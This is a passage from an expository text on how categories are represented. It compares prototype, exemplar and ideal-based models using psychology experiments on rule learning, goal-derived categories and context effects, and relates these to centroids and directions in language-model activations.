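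A category with several groups can still be linearly separable, depending on where the non-members lie. A flat boundary exists only if the convex hull of the members doesn't overlap that of the non-members. In the "or" case, the line between the two members misses the origin. In the exclusive-or case, the line between the members crosses the line between the non-members, so the hulls overlap. If the centroids of the members and non-members coincide, the hulls share that point and no flat boundary can separate them, but hulls can also overlap when the centroids differ.

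Whether the difference of means works can also change from layer to layer. If a later layer computed the product of the two coordinates, that product would be $+1$ for every member and $-1$ for every non-member, and the difference of means would separate them perfectly. Otherwise the boundary has to be curved, as in concept activation regions, which are an alternative to a single direction.

### Six rules and how hard people find them

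People can learn categories whose difference of means is zero. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins showed this in 1961 with eight figures that combined two shapes, two colours and two sizes. The many ways to divide these figures into two categories of four fall into six types, if divisions that differ only by rotation or reflection count as the same.

The original study had six participants. *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated it with 120 students, each of whom learned two of the six types. A student saw one figure at a time, chose a category and was told the right answer. Training ended when the student had made no errors in four consecutive rounds of eight figures or had completed 400 trials.

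The table below gives an example of each type. The difference of means is calculated with each feature coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and the next column lists how many of the eight figures it sorts correctly. The error rates are averaged over all of learning.

| Type | Example of the rule | Difference of means | Figures sorted correctly | Students' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares against triangles | (2, 0, 0) | 8 | 1.0% |
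| II | Black squares and white triangles against the rest | (0, 0, 0) | No direction | 3.2% |
| III | As I, but swap a square with a triangle that differs from it in two features | (1, 1, 0) | 4, with 4 ties | 6.1% |
| IV | As I, but swap a square with a triangle that differs from it in all three features | (1, 1, 1) | 8 | 6.5% |
| V | As I, but swap a square with a triangle that differs from it only in shape | (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 7.5% |
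| VI | An odd number of three chosen features against an even number | (0, 0, 0) | No direction | 14.3% |

Type II applies exclusive or to two dimensions and ignores the third. Type IV is the rule "at least two of three features", the simple family-resemblance category described above. A learner who relied on the difference of means could master only Types I and IV. The students learned Type II faster than Type IV (85 trials on average, compared with 127), and 36 of the 40 who attempted Type VI also mastered it.

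Shepard and colleagues suggested that people learn Type II quickly because they can ignore the irrelevant dimension, whereas Types III to V require attention to all three dimensions. But when people can't easily attend to the dimensions separately, as with the brightness and saturation of a colour, Type II becomes harder than Types III to V.

Central tendency still had some influence. In types III to V, students made the fewest errors on the members that best fit the main regularity, and the most on the exceptions. A stored average could explain this pattern, but there are other possible explanations.

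### Comparing with every member

In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed an exemplar model in which the probability of putting item $x$ in category $J$ is the share of the total similarity that comes from the remembered members of $J$:

$$P(J\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{h\in J}s(x,h)}{\sum_{\text{all }h}s(x,h)}.$$

The similarity of two items is the product of one factor per dimension. The factor is 1 if the items match on that dimension and between 0 and 1 if they don't, and it is smaller for more conspicuous differences. One mismatch can therefore outweigh many matches. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a human being in most ways but which people don't mistake for one.

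Multiplication also gives extra weight to close neighbours. Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by the same factor $s$. An item that differs from one member in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of $s+s^3$. An item that differs from both in two features has a total of $2s^2$, which is smaller by $s(1-s)^2$. A measure that only adds up matching features would give both items the same total, because both average two mismatches.

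Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986 extends the idea to dimensions with any number of values. Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2010), in *Ideal representations in a similarity space*, give its similarity function as

$$s(x,h)=e^{-d(x,h)},\qquad d(x,h)=c\Bigl(\sum_k w_k|x_k-h_k|^r\Bigr)^{1/r}.$$

The weights $w_k$ represent attention to each dimension and add up to 1. The sensitivity $c$ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. The distance is a straight line when $r=2$ and the sum of the differences along each dimension when $r=1$. With $r=1$, the exponential of the sum is a product of exponentials, so Medin and Schaffer's multiplicative rule is a special case.

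Because this similarity is not linear, the model can solve the exclusive-or case. Let $s$ be the similarity of two items that differ in one dimension. An item at $(1,1)$ matches itself and differs from its fellow member in both dimensions, for a total of $1+s^2$. It differs from each non-member in one dimension, for a total of $2s$. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

$$\frac{1+s^2}{(1+s)^2},$$

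which exceeds one half whenever $s<1$. A prototype model that compares the item with the two centroids gets exactly one half, because both are at the origin.

The attention weights can also explain why Type II was easier than Type IV. This example assumes that $c=3$, that features differ by one unit, and that the learner has stored all eight figures equally well. With attention spread evenly over the three dimensions, the model's average accuracy is 61% for Type II and 69% for Type IV. Shifting all attention to the two relevant dimensions raises accuracy on Type II to 70%, while dropping a dimension lowers accuracy on Type IV to 66%. Type II becomes easier only if the sensitivity $c$ is high enough; at $c=1$, Type IV is easier either way. Nosofsky and colleagues compared four models with their students' learning curves, and ALCOVE, an exemplar model that learns its attention weights from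 errors, fit best.

If people did compare items with prototypes, they should find linearly separable categories easier to learn. Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, tested this in four experiments and found no evidence that linear separability is a major constraint. The last experiment shows how to make the comparison fair. It used items with three two-valued features and these two pairs of categories:

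- linearly separable: {100, 010, 001} against {011, 101, 110}
- not linearly separable: {001, 010, 110} against {100, 011, 101}

In both pairs, an item shares an average of 1 feature with another member of its own category and 1⅓ features with a member of the other category. But in the second pair, each category contains close neighbours, such as 010 and 110. With $s=0.2$, the exemplar rule predicts 78% accuracy for the inseparable pair and 73% for the separable one.

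The 32 participants in that experiment did about equally well on both, but only 11 reached the learning criterion, so the lack of a difference was weak evidence. A later replication with 270 students found a clear advantage for the inseparable pair, with 81% correct answers during training compared with 75% for the other pair. The exemplar rule predicts an advantage in this direction, while a prototype model predicts the opposite.

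### Several averages instead of one

SUSTAIN, a model that Love and colleagues developed, falls between keeping one average per category and storing every member. It begins with one cluster, centred on the first item. Each later item goes to the cluster most similar to it, and that cluster predicts the category. If the prediction is right, the cluster's centre moves a small fraction of the way towards the item, so the centre ends up near the middle of the cluster's members. If the prediction is wrong, the model creates a new cluster centred on that item. For example, if SUSTAIN classifies a bat as a bird and the correct category is mammal, it creates a separate cluster for bats.

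The number of clusters SUSTAIN uses roughly follows the difficulty of the six rules. Its most common solutions have two clusters for Type I, four for Type II, six for Types III to V and eight for Type VI, where every figure needs its own. One cluster per category would be enough for Type IV, and SUSTAIN occasionally finds that solution when the figures appear in a favourable order, but it usually uses six. The number of averages a learner ends up with therefore depends on the order of the examples as well as on the category.

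The varying abstraction model divides the members of each category into subsets, replaces each subset with its average, and compares new items with those averages using the same similarity function as the exemplar model. One subset per category gives the prototype model, one subset per member gives the exemplar model, and other divisions give models between the two. For Medin and Schaffer's most widely used pair of categories, one with five members and one with four, there are 52 ways to divide the first and 15 to divide the second, which gives 780 models.

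In *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms fitted all 780 models to thirty published data sets. Twenty-five different models fitted at least one data set best. The exemplar model was best on only two and the prototype model on none, but the exemplar model had the best average rank, about 83, compared with 252 for the prototype model. The average ranks are more informative than the number of wins, because with 778 intermediate models, one of them will often come first by fitting the noise slightly better. These ranks favour models that do little or no averaging.

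These are tiny artificial categories. For everyday categories, researchers usually predict typicality rather than membership, since people seldom disagree about whether a robin is a bird. Voorspoels and colleagues took eleven categories of animals and artefacts, including fish, clothes and tools, with 22 to 30 members each. They turned people's similarity ratings into a spatial map and tested which model best predicted other people's judgements of each member's typicality. In the exemplar model, a member's typicality is its summed similarity to all the members. In the prototype model, it is the member's similarity to their centroid. Nine categories gave consistent results. The exemplar model predicted best for eight of them and a model based on an ideal predicted best for the ninth, birds, while the prototype model was never really competitive.

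The "exemplars" in such a study are kinds, such as robin and sparrow, and each could itself be an average over many birds. So the result doesn't show that people remember individual robins. It is evidence against a single average for the whole category, but not against averages within its parts.

It is impossible to find how many averages a natural category needs by checking every way to divide its members, because 30 members can be divided in about $8.5\times10^{23}$ ways. In *Abstraction in Natural Language Categories*, Stukken, Voorspoels and colleagues propose a shortcut for 44 fruits and 41 birds. For each number of clusters, they use k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, to choose a single division, and then correlate the model's predictions with typicality ratings. Their short paper doesn't report which number of clusters fits best. The same procedure would work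 on a network's activations.

A model can move between the prototype and exemplar extremes without explicit clusters. *Abstraction and Generalization* compared models on three artificial and three natural category structures and found that the varying abstraction model and an exemplar model with adjustable sensitivity both performed well. For example, suppose the similarity between an item $x$ and a stored member $h$ is $e^{-c^2\|x-h\|^2}$, where $c$ is the sensitivity. For small $c$, this is approximately $1-c^2\|x-h\|^2$, and its average over the members depends on $x$ only through the squared distance to the centroid. At low sensitivity, an exemplar model therefore ranks items almost exactly as a prototype model would, and raising $c$ makes the ranking depend more on the separate groups.

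### The case for prototypes

Defenders of prototypes object to the tests. In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) point out that research had concentrated on small, poorly differentiated categories and on performance at the end of training, and that both may encourage people to memorise members. Three or four members per category are easy to memorise, and an average helps little when categories overlap so much. In Medin and Schwanenflugel's last experiment, items even shared more features with the other category than with their own.

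*Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) repeated earlier studies with larger and better differentiated categories. Both the learning data and the models suggested that prototypes and linear separability may have more influence on such categories. The psychologist Gregory Murphy makes a related argument in *The Big Book of Concepts*. According to Metapsychology's review, he stresses that ordinary categories have many instances and a rich structure, and are easier to learn than the contrived ones in most experiments. He also thinks exemplar theory explains less about other phenomena, such as how infants learn concepts.

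The objection is a good one for artificial categories, but it doesn't refute the results for fish and tools, which are ordinary categories with more than twenty members each. Those categories are broad, though, and a narrower one may well have a single centre. Dieciuc and Folstein (2018), in *Typicality*, describe a brain-imaging study by Iordan and colleagues that used averages much as interpretability researchers use centroids. Participants looked at pictures from eight categories, such as cats and cars, and the researchers averaged the brain activity for each category. The activity for typical members was closer to the average than the activity for atypical ones. Dieciuc and Folstein also note that exemplar models predict typicality effects too, because an item near the centre is similar to many members. The imaging result therefore shows that the average is a reasonable description of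 those categories, but it doesn't show whether the brain stores that average.

People seem at first to expect a category to form a single group. In *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure*, Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak (1986) varied how a category's members were distributed. Participants learned categories with several peaks more slowly than those with one, and early in learning they responded as if the categories with several peaks had only one.

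Time pressure has a similar effect. In the three data sets that Vanpaemel and colleagues identify as having a response deadline, the prototype model had an average rank of 13 among the 780 models, and the exemplar model 138. The best model for these data sets used one average for one category and two for the other. But not all the data fit a simple progression from averages to individual members. In two data sets from early in learning, the exemplar model had an average rank of 19 and the prototype model 528. Those categories had only five and four members, so Smith and Minda would expect them to be easy to memorise.

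*Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* found the reverse of that progression, using a task designed to encourage both strategies. During interim tests, signs of prototypes appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior hippocampus, and signs of exemplars appeared in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex. By the final test, only the signs of prototypes remained.

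## Goal-derived and ad hoc categories

Fish resemble one another, and most tools have something in common with other tools, but the things a person would save from a burning house may have nothing in common except being worth saving. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) lists children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket, which hardly anyone would group together without thinking of a fire.

Some properties tend to occur together. An animal with feathers is much more likely to fly and build nests than to swim and have gills. Everyday categories such as birds and fish, which psychologists call taxonomic, follow these correlations, so their members share many features. Ad hoc categories cut across them. Things to save from a burning house can include a dog and a stereo, but the dog has more in common with the mammals outside the house than with the stereo. Barsalou calls a category ad hoc if it violates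 these correlations and most people don't usually think of it.

A category can stop being ad hoc with repeated use. "Things to pack in a suitcase" may be new to a first-time traveller but is routine for a pilot. Barsalou therefore introduced the broader term "goal-derived category" for every category that cuts across correlated properties and serves a goal, whether it is newly made up or has been used for years.

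Some goal-derived categories are so familiar that they have their own word. Barsalou (2026), in *Ad Hoc Categories*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of food. Apples, salmon and bread come from different taxonomic categories, and what unites them is that people eat them. "Buyer", "merchandise" and "payment" are further examples. A short, common noun is therefore no guarantee that the things it names resemble one another. (The entry keeps this sense of "ad hoc" apart from the claim that all concepts are ad hoc because they adapt to each situation.)

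### Composed from a goal

A child can learn what a bird is from examples, by noticing what the birds have in common. With a goal-derived category, people form the concept first and then look for examples. On Barsalou's account, someone planning a holiday begins with a frame, a mental outline with slots for the destination, the transport and the luggage. The planner then refines each slot with constraints, which every candidate has to meet, and optimisations, which make some candidates better than others. Someone who lives in Glasgow might want a destination they can reach by train (a constraint) with as few stops as possible (an optimisation). They then look for places that fit this concept, such as Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris.

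The constraint determines which places belong to the category, and the optimisation ranks them. The property value that would best serve the goal, here a journey with no stops, is called an ideal. Few or no members may reach it.

Because people have the criterion first, they can recognise members they have never thought of as members. *Getting Situated* (Edinger and Goldstone, 2022) gives the example of a passenger on a sinking cruise ship who needs something to prevent drowning. The passenger can infer from a basketball's buoyancy that it would work, without ever having seen one used that way. Averaging can't replace this step, because an analyst needs a list of members to compute a centroid for "things that keep a person afloat", and someone must already have applied the criterion to make that list. The centroid also reflects any other features the listed members happen to share.

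### What makes a good example

Across the experiments in a 1983 paper, Barsalou found that members of categories made up on the spot differed in typicality as much as members of ordinary categories, even though the links in memory between the categories and their members were much weaker. The made-up categories included "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" and "things that could fall on your head". In one experiment, participants read a short story that set the scene, picked out the members from six items, and then ranked all six by how good a member each was.

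His explanation at the time, following Rosch and Mervis, was that people compare each item with a concept made up of the properties that are common among members and rare among non-members. If so, the most typical members should be those most similar to the other members.

Barsalou tested that implication in 1985, in *Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories*. Experiment 1 used nine goal-derived and nine taxonomic categories with 348 exemplars in total. People rated how good an example each one was of its category. Further ratings provided three possible predictors of typicality:

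- For central tendency, people rated how similar the exemplars were to one another, and an exemplar's score was its average similarity to the rest of its category.
- For ideals, Barsalou chose a dimension relevant to each category's goal, such as calories for diet foods, and people rated each exemplar on it.
- For frequency of instantiation, people estimated how often they had come across the exemplar as a member of that category.

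Central tendency correlated with typicality at 0.63 in the taxonomic categories and 0.38 in the goal-derived ones. Because the predictors overlap, Barsalou also computed partial correlations, which measure how closely one predictor follows typicality when the others are held constant. The partial correlation for central tendency rose to 0.71 in the taxonomic categories and fell to 0.05 in the goal-derived ones. For ideals, the partial correlations were 0.45 and 0.44, respectively.

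The formula for a single control variable shows how the same adjustment can raise one correlation and almost eliminate another. If $x$ is central tendency, $y$ is typicality and $z$ is the control, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that $z$ has a correlation of 0.5 with central tendency and 0.7 with typicality. A raw correlation of 0.38 then shrinks to 0.05, because nearly all of it came from what both share with $z$. Now suppose that $z$ is unrelated to central tendency but has a correlation of 0.46 with typicality. Removing $z$ takes away variation that central tendency could never have explained, and 0.63 rises to 0.71. (These values of $z$ are invented, and Barsalou controlled for more than one variable.)

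Squaring a partial correlation gives the share of the remaining variation that the predictor explains. Central tendency explained half of it in the taxonomic categories but only about 0.25% in the goal-derived ones, while ideals explained about a fifth in both. Ideals therefore matter in both kinds of category, and goal-derived categories differ in that central tendency explains almost none of the variation.

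The overall figures also hide differences between individual categories. Vegetables are a taxonomic category, but a vegetable's typicality depends on both family resemblance and how close it comes to the ideal of being as nutritious as possible. The researcher chose the ideal dimensions by intuition, so a poor choice for one category would make ideals look less important there than they are.

Voorspoels and colleagues removed that element of choice. They tested ten ad hoc categories alongside the taxonomic ones described earlier, including wedding gifts, things to take to the beach and things to rescue from a burning house. For each category, 80 people suggested members, 30 rated how typical the 20 to 25 selected members were, and 60 sorted those members into piles. The more often two members shared a pile, the closer together the researchers placed them in a map with three to six dimensions.

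They then compared the same prototype and exemplar models with the ideal dimension model, in which typicality is how far a member lies along a direction $v$,

$$T(x)=\frac{x\cdot v}{\|v\|},$$

and the data determine which direction that is. Nine of the ten categories gave consistent results, and the direction was the best model for seven of them. The comparison used each model's average fit over all its possible settings, so a model couldn't win merely by being flexible.

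The two exceptions were hunting weapons, which may be an established category by now, and things used to bake an apple pie, for which no model worked well. Where the direction was the best model, its correlation with typicality at the best setting exceeded 0.6 for most categories, but not for ways to win an election or ways to travel from Brussels to London. The result shows that some direction in the map orders the members well, as would be expected if people were judging them by an ideal, but it doesn't identify that direction.

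Ideals also matter beyond ad hoc categories. Barsalou's entry cites studies that found them in personality traits such as extroversion and in categories of consumer products. Tree experts, such as landscapers, consider a tree a better example if it is extreme on dimensions that matter to them, such as height.

### An average diet food

An average can fail here even when the category forms a single group. In an illustrative example with rounded calorie counts, five diet foods average 70 calories per serving, while the ideal is zero.

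| Food | Calories | Distance from the average | Rank by closeness to the average | Rank by closeness to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celery | 10 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| Tomato | 20 | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| Orange | 60 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Yoghurt | 100 | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Chicken | 160 | 90 | 5 | 5 |

The orange is closest to the average, while celery, the best diet food, is fourth closest out of five. The rank correlation between the two orderings is only 0.1. The data have no gap, the rule has no "or", and 70 calories is a plausible value for a diet food. The average correctly describes an ordinary member but not a good one, because ranking foods by closeness to it penalizes having too few calories as much as having too many.

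### What the average member is still good for

Rein, Goldwater and Markman, in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, found that the average accounts better than the ideal for how people generalise from category members. People generalise more readily from typical members than from atypical ones. If robins have a certain substance in their blood, people find it likely that all birds do, but they are less willing to conclude this from penguins. Robins are both good examples of birds and close to the average bird, so either property could explain the difference. In goal-derived categories, a good example can be far from the average member, which makes it possible to separate the two explanations.

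In their first experiment, Rein and colleagues compared twelve artefact categories, such as chairs and bicycles, with twelve "role-governed" categories, such as gift, guest and predator. Something belongs to a role-governed category because of its part in a relation (a predator hunts something). Rein and colleagues count goal-derived and ad hoc categories as role-governed, and they cite an estimate that about half of the 100 most common nouns denote roles or relations.

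Each category had an ideal member and an average one, each described by five attributes that other people had listed. The ideal predator, for example, was smart, strong, agile, cunning and camouflaged. Forty-six students rated how good an example of its category each described member was. They also imagined that the member had an unspecified "property X" and estimated what percentage of the category's other members shared it. Both scales had 11 points, and the table gives the mean ratings.

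| Categories | Good example: average member | Good example: ideal member | Basis for inference: average member | Basis for inference: ideal member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | 7.6 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Role-governed | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.2 |

For artefacts, the average member was both the better example and the stronger basis for inference in all twelve categories. For role-governed categories, the ideal member was the better example in eight out of twelve, but the average member supported the stronger inference in eleven. In one of the clearest reversals, students rated the ideal job a better example than the average job (6.8 against 5.1) but a worse basis for inference (4.4 against 6.1). The ideal's overall lead as an example was only 0.3 points, while the preference for the average in inferences was much clearer.

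A second experiment, with 65 students and invented categories of teachers, varied the two properties independently. Students who learned that a group taught physical education rated its members as better examples the more often they jogged. Inferences depended on how many of the group's characteristic activities a teacher shared, and how often the teacher jogged had no effect on them.

This result is unsurprising if similar things tend to share unknown properties. The best point to generalise from is then the one closest to all the members, and the mean has the smallest average squared distance to them. However, the property was deliberately meaningless, and people who know something about the property may reason differently. When tree experts judged which of two diseases would affect all trees, they relied on their knowledge of how diseases spread, and neither the ideal nor the average influenced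 them.

The centroid of a goal-derived category may therefore give a reasonable estimate of what its members are generally like, even though it is a poor guide to which members are best.

### From a point to a direction

These findings suggest that, in a neural network, a direction may capture a goal-derived category that a centroid can't. This is an inference from people's ratings and from geometry, and it holds only if the network encodes the dimension that matters for the goal.

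An ideal can be treated as a point too, if the point is far enough out. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and place an ideal at distance $t$ along it. When $t$ is much larger than the length of $x$,

$$\|x-tv\|\approx t-x\cdot v,$$

so ranking members by closeness to a distant ideal is almost the same as ranking them by how far they lie along $v$. When the ideal is nearby, as zero calories is for celery, distance to it works as well, but then differences on irrelevant dimensions also count. In neither case is the right point the centroid of the members.

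The difference of means can recover the right direction even though neither centroid is an ideal. Suppose the earlier example also includes three foods that dieters avoid, with 300, 400 and 500 calories. Their average is 400, so $\delta = 70-400=-330$. Multiplying each food's calories by $-330$ gives celery the highest score and chicken the lowest of the five diet foods. This is the same order that the ideal gives, and it can't be recovered from the diet foods' centroid alone.

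With more dimensions, the direction can tilt toward features that have nothing to do with the goal. Suppose a network encodes calories in hundreds on one axis and whether a food is a plant on another, with 1 for plants and 0 for everything else. Three of the five diet foods are plants, and suppose none of the fattening ones are. Then $\delta=(-3.3,\ 0.6)$, so being a plant raises a food's score as much as having about 18 fewer calories. An apple with 75 calories would outrank a slice of ham with 60.

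Goal-derived categories are especially prone to this tilt because their members come from several kinds of thing. Write an activation as $h=c+g\,v$, where $c$ depends on the kind (animal, furniture, document), $g$ is the value on the goal dimension and $v$ is that dimension's direction. Averaging gives

$$\delta=(\bar c_+-\bar c_-)+(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)\,v.$$

The first term disappears only if the examples and non-examples have the same average $c$. Matching them by kind would achieve this. For "things to save from a fire", an analyst could pair a passport with a takeaway menu and a wedding ring with a bottle cap. Comparing passports, rings and pets with random words would leave the first term in place. If the network doesn't encode how valuable things are to their owners, the second term is zero and $\delta$ contains only differences between kinds.

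Whether networks encode such dimensions is uncertain. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* argues that neural-network models of human semantic memory easily explain why information about average members is easy to retrieve, since many similar members share it. Explaining ideals is harder, and seems to require "a homunculus operating outside the model". That argument applies less to networks trained to distinguish a category from its alternatives. A linear output $v\cdot h+b$ increases steadily along $v$, so it is highest for extreme members even if training never specified an ideal.

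Language models also learn some properties better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models represent roughly 4,400 words. The models without grounding in the senses matched people less well on features tied to perception and movement. The category "things that could replace a hammer" depends on weight, hardness and grip, so a direction for it may be harder to find than one for "things to declare at customs".

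Some goals don't fit a single direction. The best diet food has no calories and tastes great, so a direction has to set how much taste counts relative to calories. A baby's bath should be neither hot nor cold, so the ideal temperature is a point rather than a direction. People also sometimes change the criterion they use. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, participants judged the same items for three ordinary and three ad hoc categories twice, a month apart. Few gave identical answers both times, and some of the inconsistencies came from using a different criterion rather than applying the same one more or less strictly.

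### Tests on language models

Early tests produced very low scores. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested only taxonomic categories and found that language models were modestly sensitive to people's typicality ratings. Edinger and Goldstone then took 91 prompts from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "something a clown carries", and counted how many of the seven listed answers each model produced. They compared three versions of BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each context, with older methods that give every word one fixed vector.

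Even the best model averaged only about one correct answer among its first 20 on the ad hoc prompts and two on the taxonomic ones. When the researchers embedded the prompts in a longer description of a situation, BERT's average rose from 1.5 to 3 correct answers, out of as many as 200 attempts. The fixed vectors averaged less than 0.5 and hardly benefited from the longer text. The scoring was strict, since a sensible answer counted as wrong if the audience hadn't given it often enough. The comparison showed that context helped with ad hoc categories in particular, but it is weak evidence of what today's much larger models can do.

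In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) examined whether ideals influence a model's answers. They asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, such as hours of television a day, for the ideal amount, and for the first number that came to mind. For 24 out of 36 topics, the first number fell on the same side of the average as the ideal, which they interpret as a bias towards the ideal.

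The individual answers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the model tended to give small numbers whatever the question. For 32 of the 36 topics, the mean first number was between 2 and 6. It was 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day, although GPT-4 had put the average at 2,400. A model that always answered 3.5 would also have been on the same side of the average as the ideal for 24 topics, because most of the ideals were below the average.

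A second experiment is better protected against this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of how many hours 100 people spent on it, with grades that marked either more or fewer hours as better. The model reported the average accurately, but the first number it gave shifted towards the better end. GPT-4 could therefore use both an average and an ideal that it had just learned from a prompt. But the experiment concerns a quantity with a stated value, and doesn't show how the model represents a category with members as different as a dog and a stereo.

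In *Lexical Search Dynamics in Taxonomic, Thematic, and Ad hoc Categories* (2025), Hambric, Jones and Kumar gave people one minute to list members of a category and analysed about 500 to 600 lists for each category. They measured the similarity of consecutive answers with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a text into 512 numbers. Consecutive answers were less similar, by about 0.10 on average, for the ad hoc categories (excuses for lateness and things to save from a burning home) than for animals or occupations.

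If all the vectors have length 1 and the average cosine similarity between pairs is $c$, the centroid of a large category has a length of about $\sqrt c$, which is also the members' average cosine similarity to it. A drop in $c$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would therefore reduce the average similarity to the centroid from 0.63 to 0.55, making the centroid a weaker summary but not a useless one. This calculation is only indicative, because Hambric and colleagues measured consecutive answers rather than all pairs, and people tend to produce related answers in clusters.

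They also tested models that predict the next answer from its similarity to the previous one and from how common the word is. On a measure of improvement over random guessing, the best models scored 70 for animals and 32 for occupations, but only 9 for the burning home and 3 for excuses. Similarity in the network's space seems to explain little about how people search an ad hoc category, as one would expect if the goal guides their search.

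Other projects use the term "ad hoc" but address different questions. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (2025) concerns sorting images by a chosen context, such as the action they show. Its classes include "riding a horse" and "cutting vegetables", which are new groupings for the model but don't serve a goal in Barsalou's sense. *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames* (Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen, 2025) evaluates language models with a word game in which one clue has to link several words. *Predicting Ad Hoc Categories with Word Embeddings* (Dracheva, Jiang and Anderson, 2025) describes a plan to collect answers to prompts such as "A zoo animal you can bring on the plane" and compare human ratings with word vectors, but gives no results.

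No published study appears to have averaged a current language model's activations over the members of a goal-derived category and tested what the centroid represents. An analyst could directly apply the comparison by Voorspoels and colleagues by recording activations for the members of "things to rescue from a burning house" and checking whether people's typicality ratings follow closeness to the centroid, summed similarity to the members, or position along a direction. With 20 to 25 members and thousands of dimensions, some direction will fit almost any ratings perfectly, so the direction would have to predict the typicality of members left out of the fit.

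## Categories that change with context

Someone who reads that Mary saw a bird swimming probably pictures a duck. If Mary saw the bird on a telephone wire, a duck is an unlikely guess. "Bird" is a familiar category with no special goal behind it, but its best examples still depend on the situation. Researchers use the term "context dependence" for this and for two other changes, which affect a centroid in different ways:

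- Which members are typical can change, as with the duck. If the members and their activations stay the same, the centroid doesn't move, but it may describe a typical member in one context and not in another.
- Which items belong can change. A piece of driftwood becomes a tool when someone scrapes a picture in the sand with it. The average then covers a different set of items.
- The network's activation for the same item can change. A language model computes the activation for "duck" partly from the words before it, so even a fixed list of members has a different centroid in each context.

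### Ducks, drinks and spoons

In 1983, Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben studied how context changes typicality by timing how fast people read. *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (Medin and Shoben, 1988) describes Roth and Shoben's first experiment. Participants read "Mary was very fond of ducks" faster after a sentence about a swimming bird than after a neutral one, in which Mary watched the bird all day. They read it slowest after a sentence that mentioned a telephone wire. Members that people rate as typical without context had a speed advantage over atypical ones only after the neutral sentence.

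Roth and Shoben also collected typicality ratings for drinks. Participants rated coffee most typical, followed by tea and then milk, for a mid-morning break, but coffee, then milk, then tea for a truck driver having a doughnut. Dieciuc and Folstein point out that milk came ahead of tea in the second case even though tea is more similar to coffee. This rules out the simple explanation that context determines the best example and people rank the rest by their similarity to it. Roth (1980), in *Context Effects on the Representation of Meaning*, had reached the same conclusion from ratings, and found that typicality without context had no effect on timed decisions once a context sentence was present. Roth and Shoben concluded that context completely restructures typicality.

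That conclusion is probably too strong, because a sentence about a particular bird also gives evidence about what kind of bird it is. Roth's participants rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category word in that sentence. They could have decided that Mary's bird was a duck without changing their view of how typical ducks are of birds in general.

The second experiment in Barsalou's 1985 paper is less open to this objection. It used invented categories, so it could test what causes typicality instead of only measuring correlations. Central tendency and closeness to an ideal both affected typicality, to a degree that depended on context. An ideal could determine how typical a category's members were in one context, and central tendency could produce a different order in another. A centroid might therefore predict typicality well in one context and fail in another, even if no member's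 activation has changed.

Some of the variation in ordinary typicality ratings may also come from contexts people supply for themselves. Dieciuc and Folstein report a 2006 study by Yeh and Barsalou in which the correlation between different people's ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.70 when the researchers specified a context. But Kim and Murphy found in 2011 that asking people to adopt another perspective changed their judgements of ideals but not of typicality. Dieciuc and Folstein reconcile such results by separating structural typicality, which reflects stored correlations between features, from functional typicality, which depends on which parts of that knowledge a task uses.

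Even a single adjective can provide a context. Medin and Shoben's participants judged small spoons more typical than large ones, but among wooden spoons they judged large ones more typical. The points that represent the spoons don't have to move to explain this, because the word "wooden" may just select one of the two groups of spoons described earlier. Their second experiment is harder to explain this way. Participants judged grey to be more similar to white than to black for hair, but more similar to black than to white for clouds. If the three colours were fixed points and the measure of distance were also fixed, grey couldn't be closer to white for one noun and closer to black for another, so either the points or the measure must depend on the noun.

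### Changes in membership

A penguin may be a poor example of a bird in Montreal and a good one in the Antarctic, but it is a bird in both places. Caplan and Barr (1988), in *A Comparison of Context Effects for Typicality and Category Membership Ratings*, tested whether context affects membership as much as typicality. They gave 31 adults two members from each of ten categories, in contexts that favoured one or the other. For boats, they used a raft and a ferry, in contexts about boys exploring a stream and cars crossing to an island. A reversal occurred when a participant rated one member higher in the first context and the other higher in the second.

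On average, 77% of participants reversed their typicality ratings, but only 37% reversed their ratings of how clearly the items belonged. Caplan and Barr didn't count ties as reversals, which may have lowered the membership figure, since ties are likely when both items are clearly members. But the instructions for both ratings asked how well the item matched what the category word had referred to in the sentence, which may have made membership look more changeable than it is.

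Caplan and Barr suggest that membership is stable when it depends on intrinsic features, such as a dog's four legs, and changes more when it depends on relations, such as being used to make something. Reversals in membership ratings were more common in categories that other people had rated as more relational, with a correlation of 0.67 across the ten categories. On this account, the rule for "tool" stays the same, and the driftwood qualifies only while someone is using it.

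Instructions alone often have little effect on how people categorise things. When Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) asked people to classify items for a technical or a practical purpose, categorisation changed significantly only in the one condition where the instructions also implied a concrete situation. In a department store, for example, people were less willing to call a television furniture, since it belongs in the electronics section.

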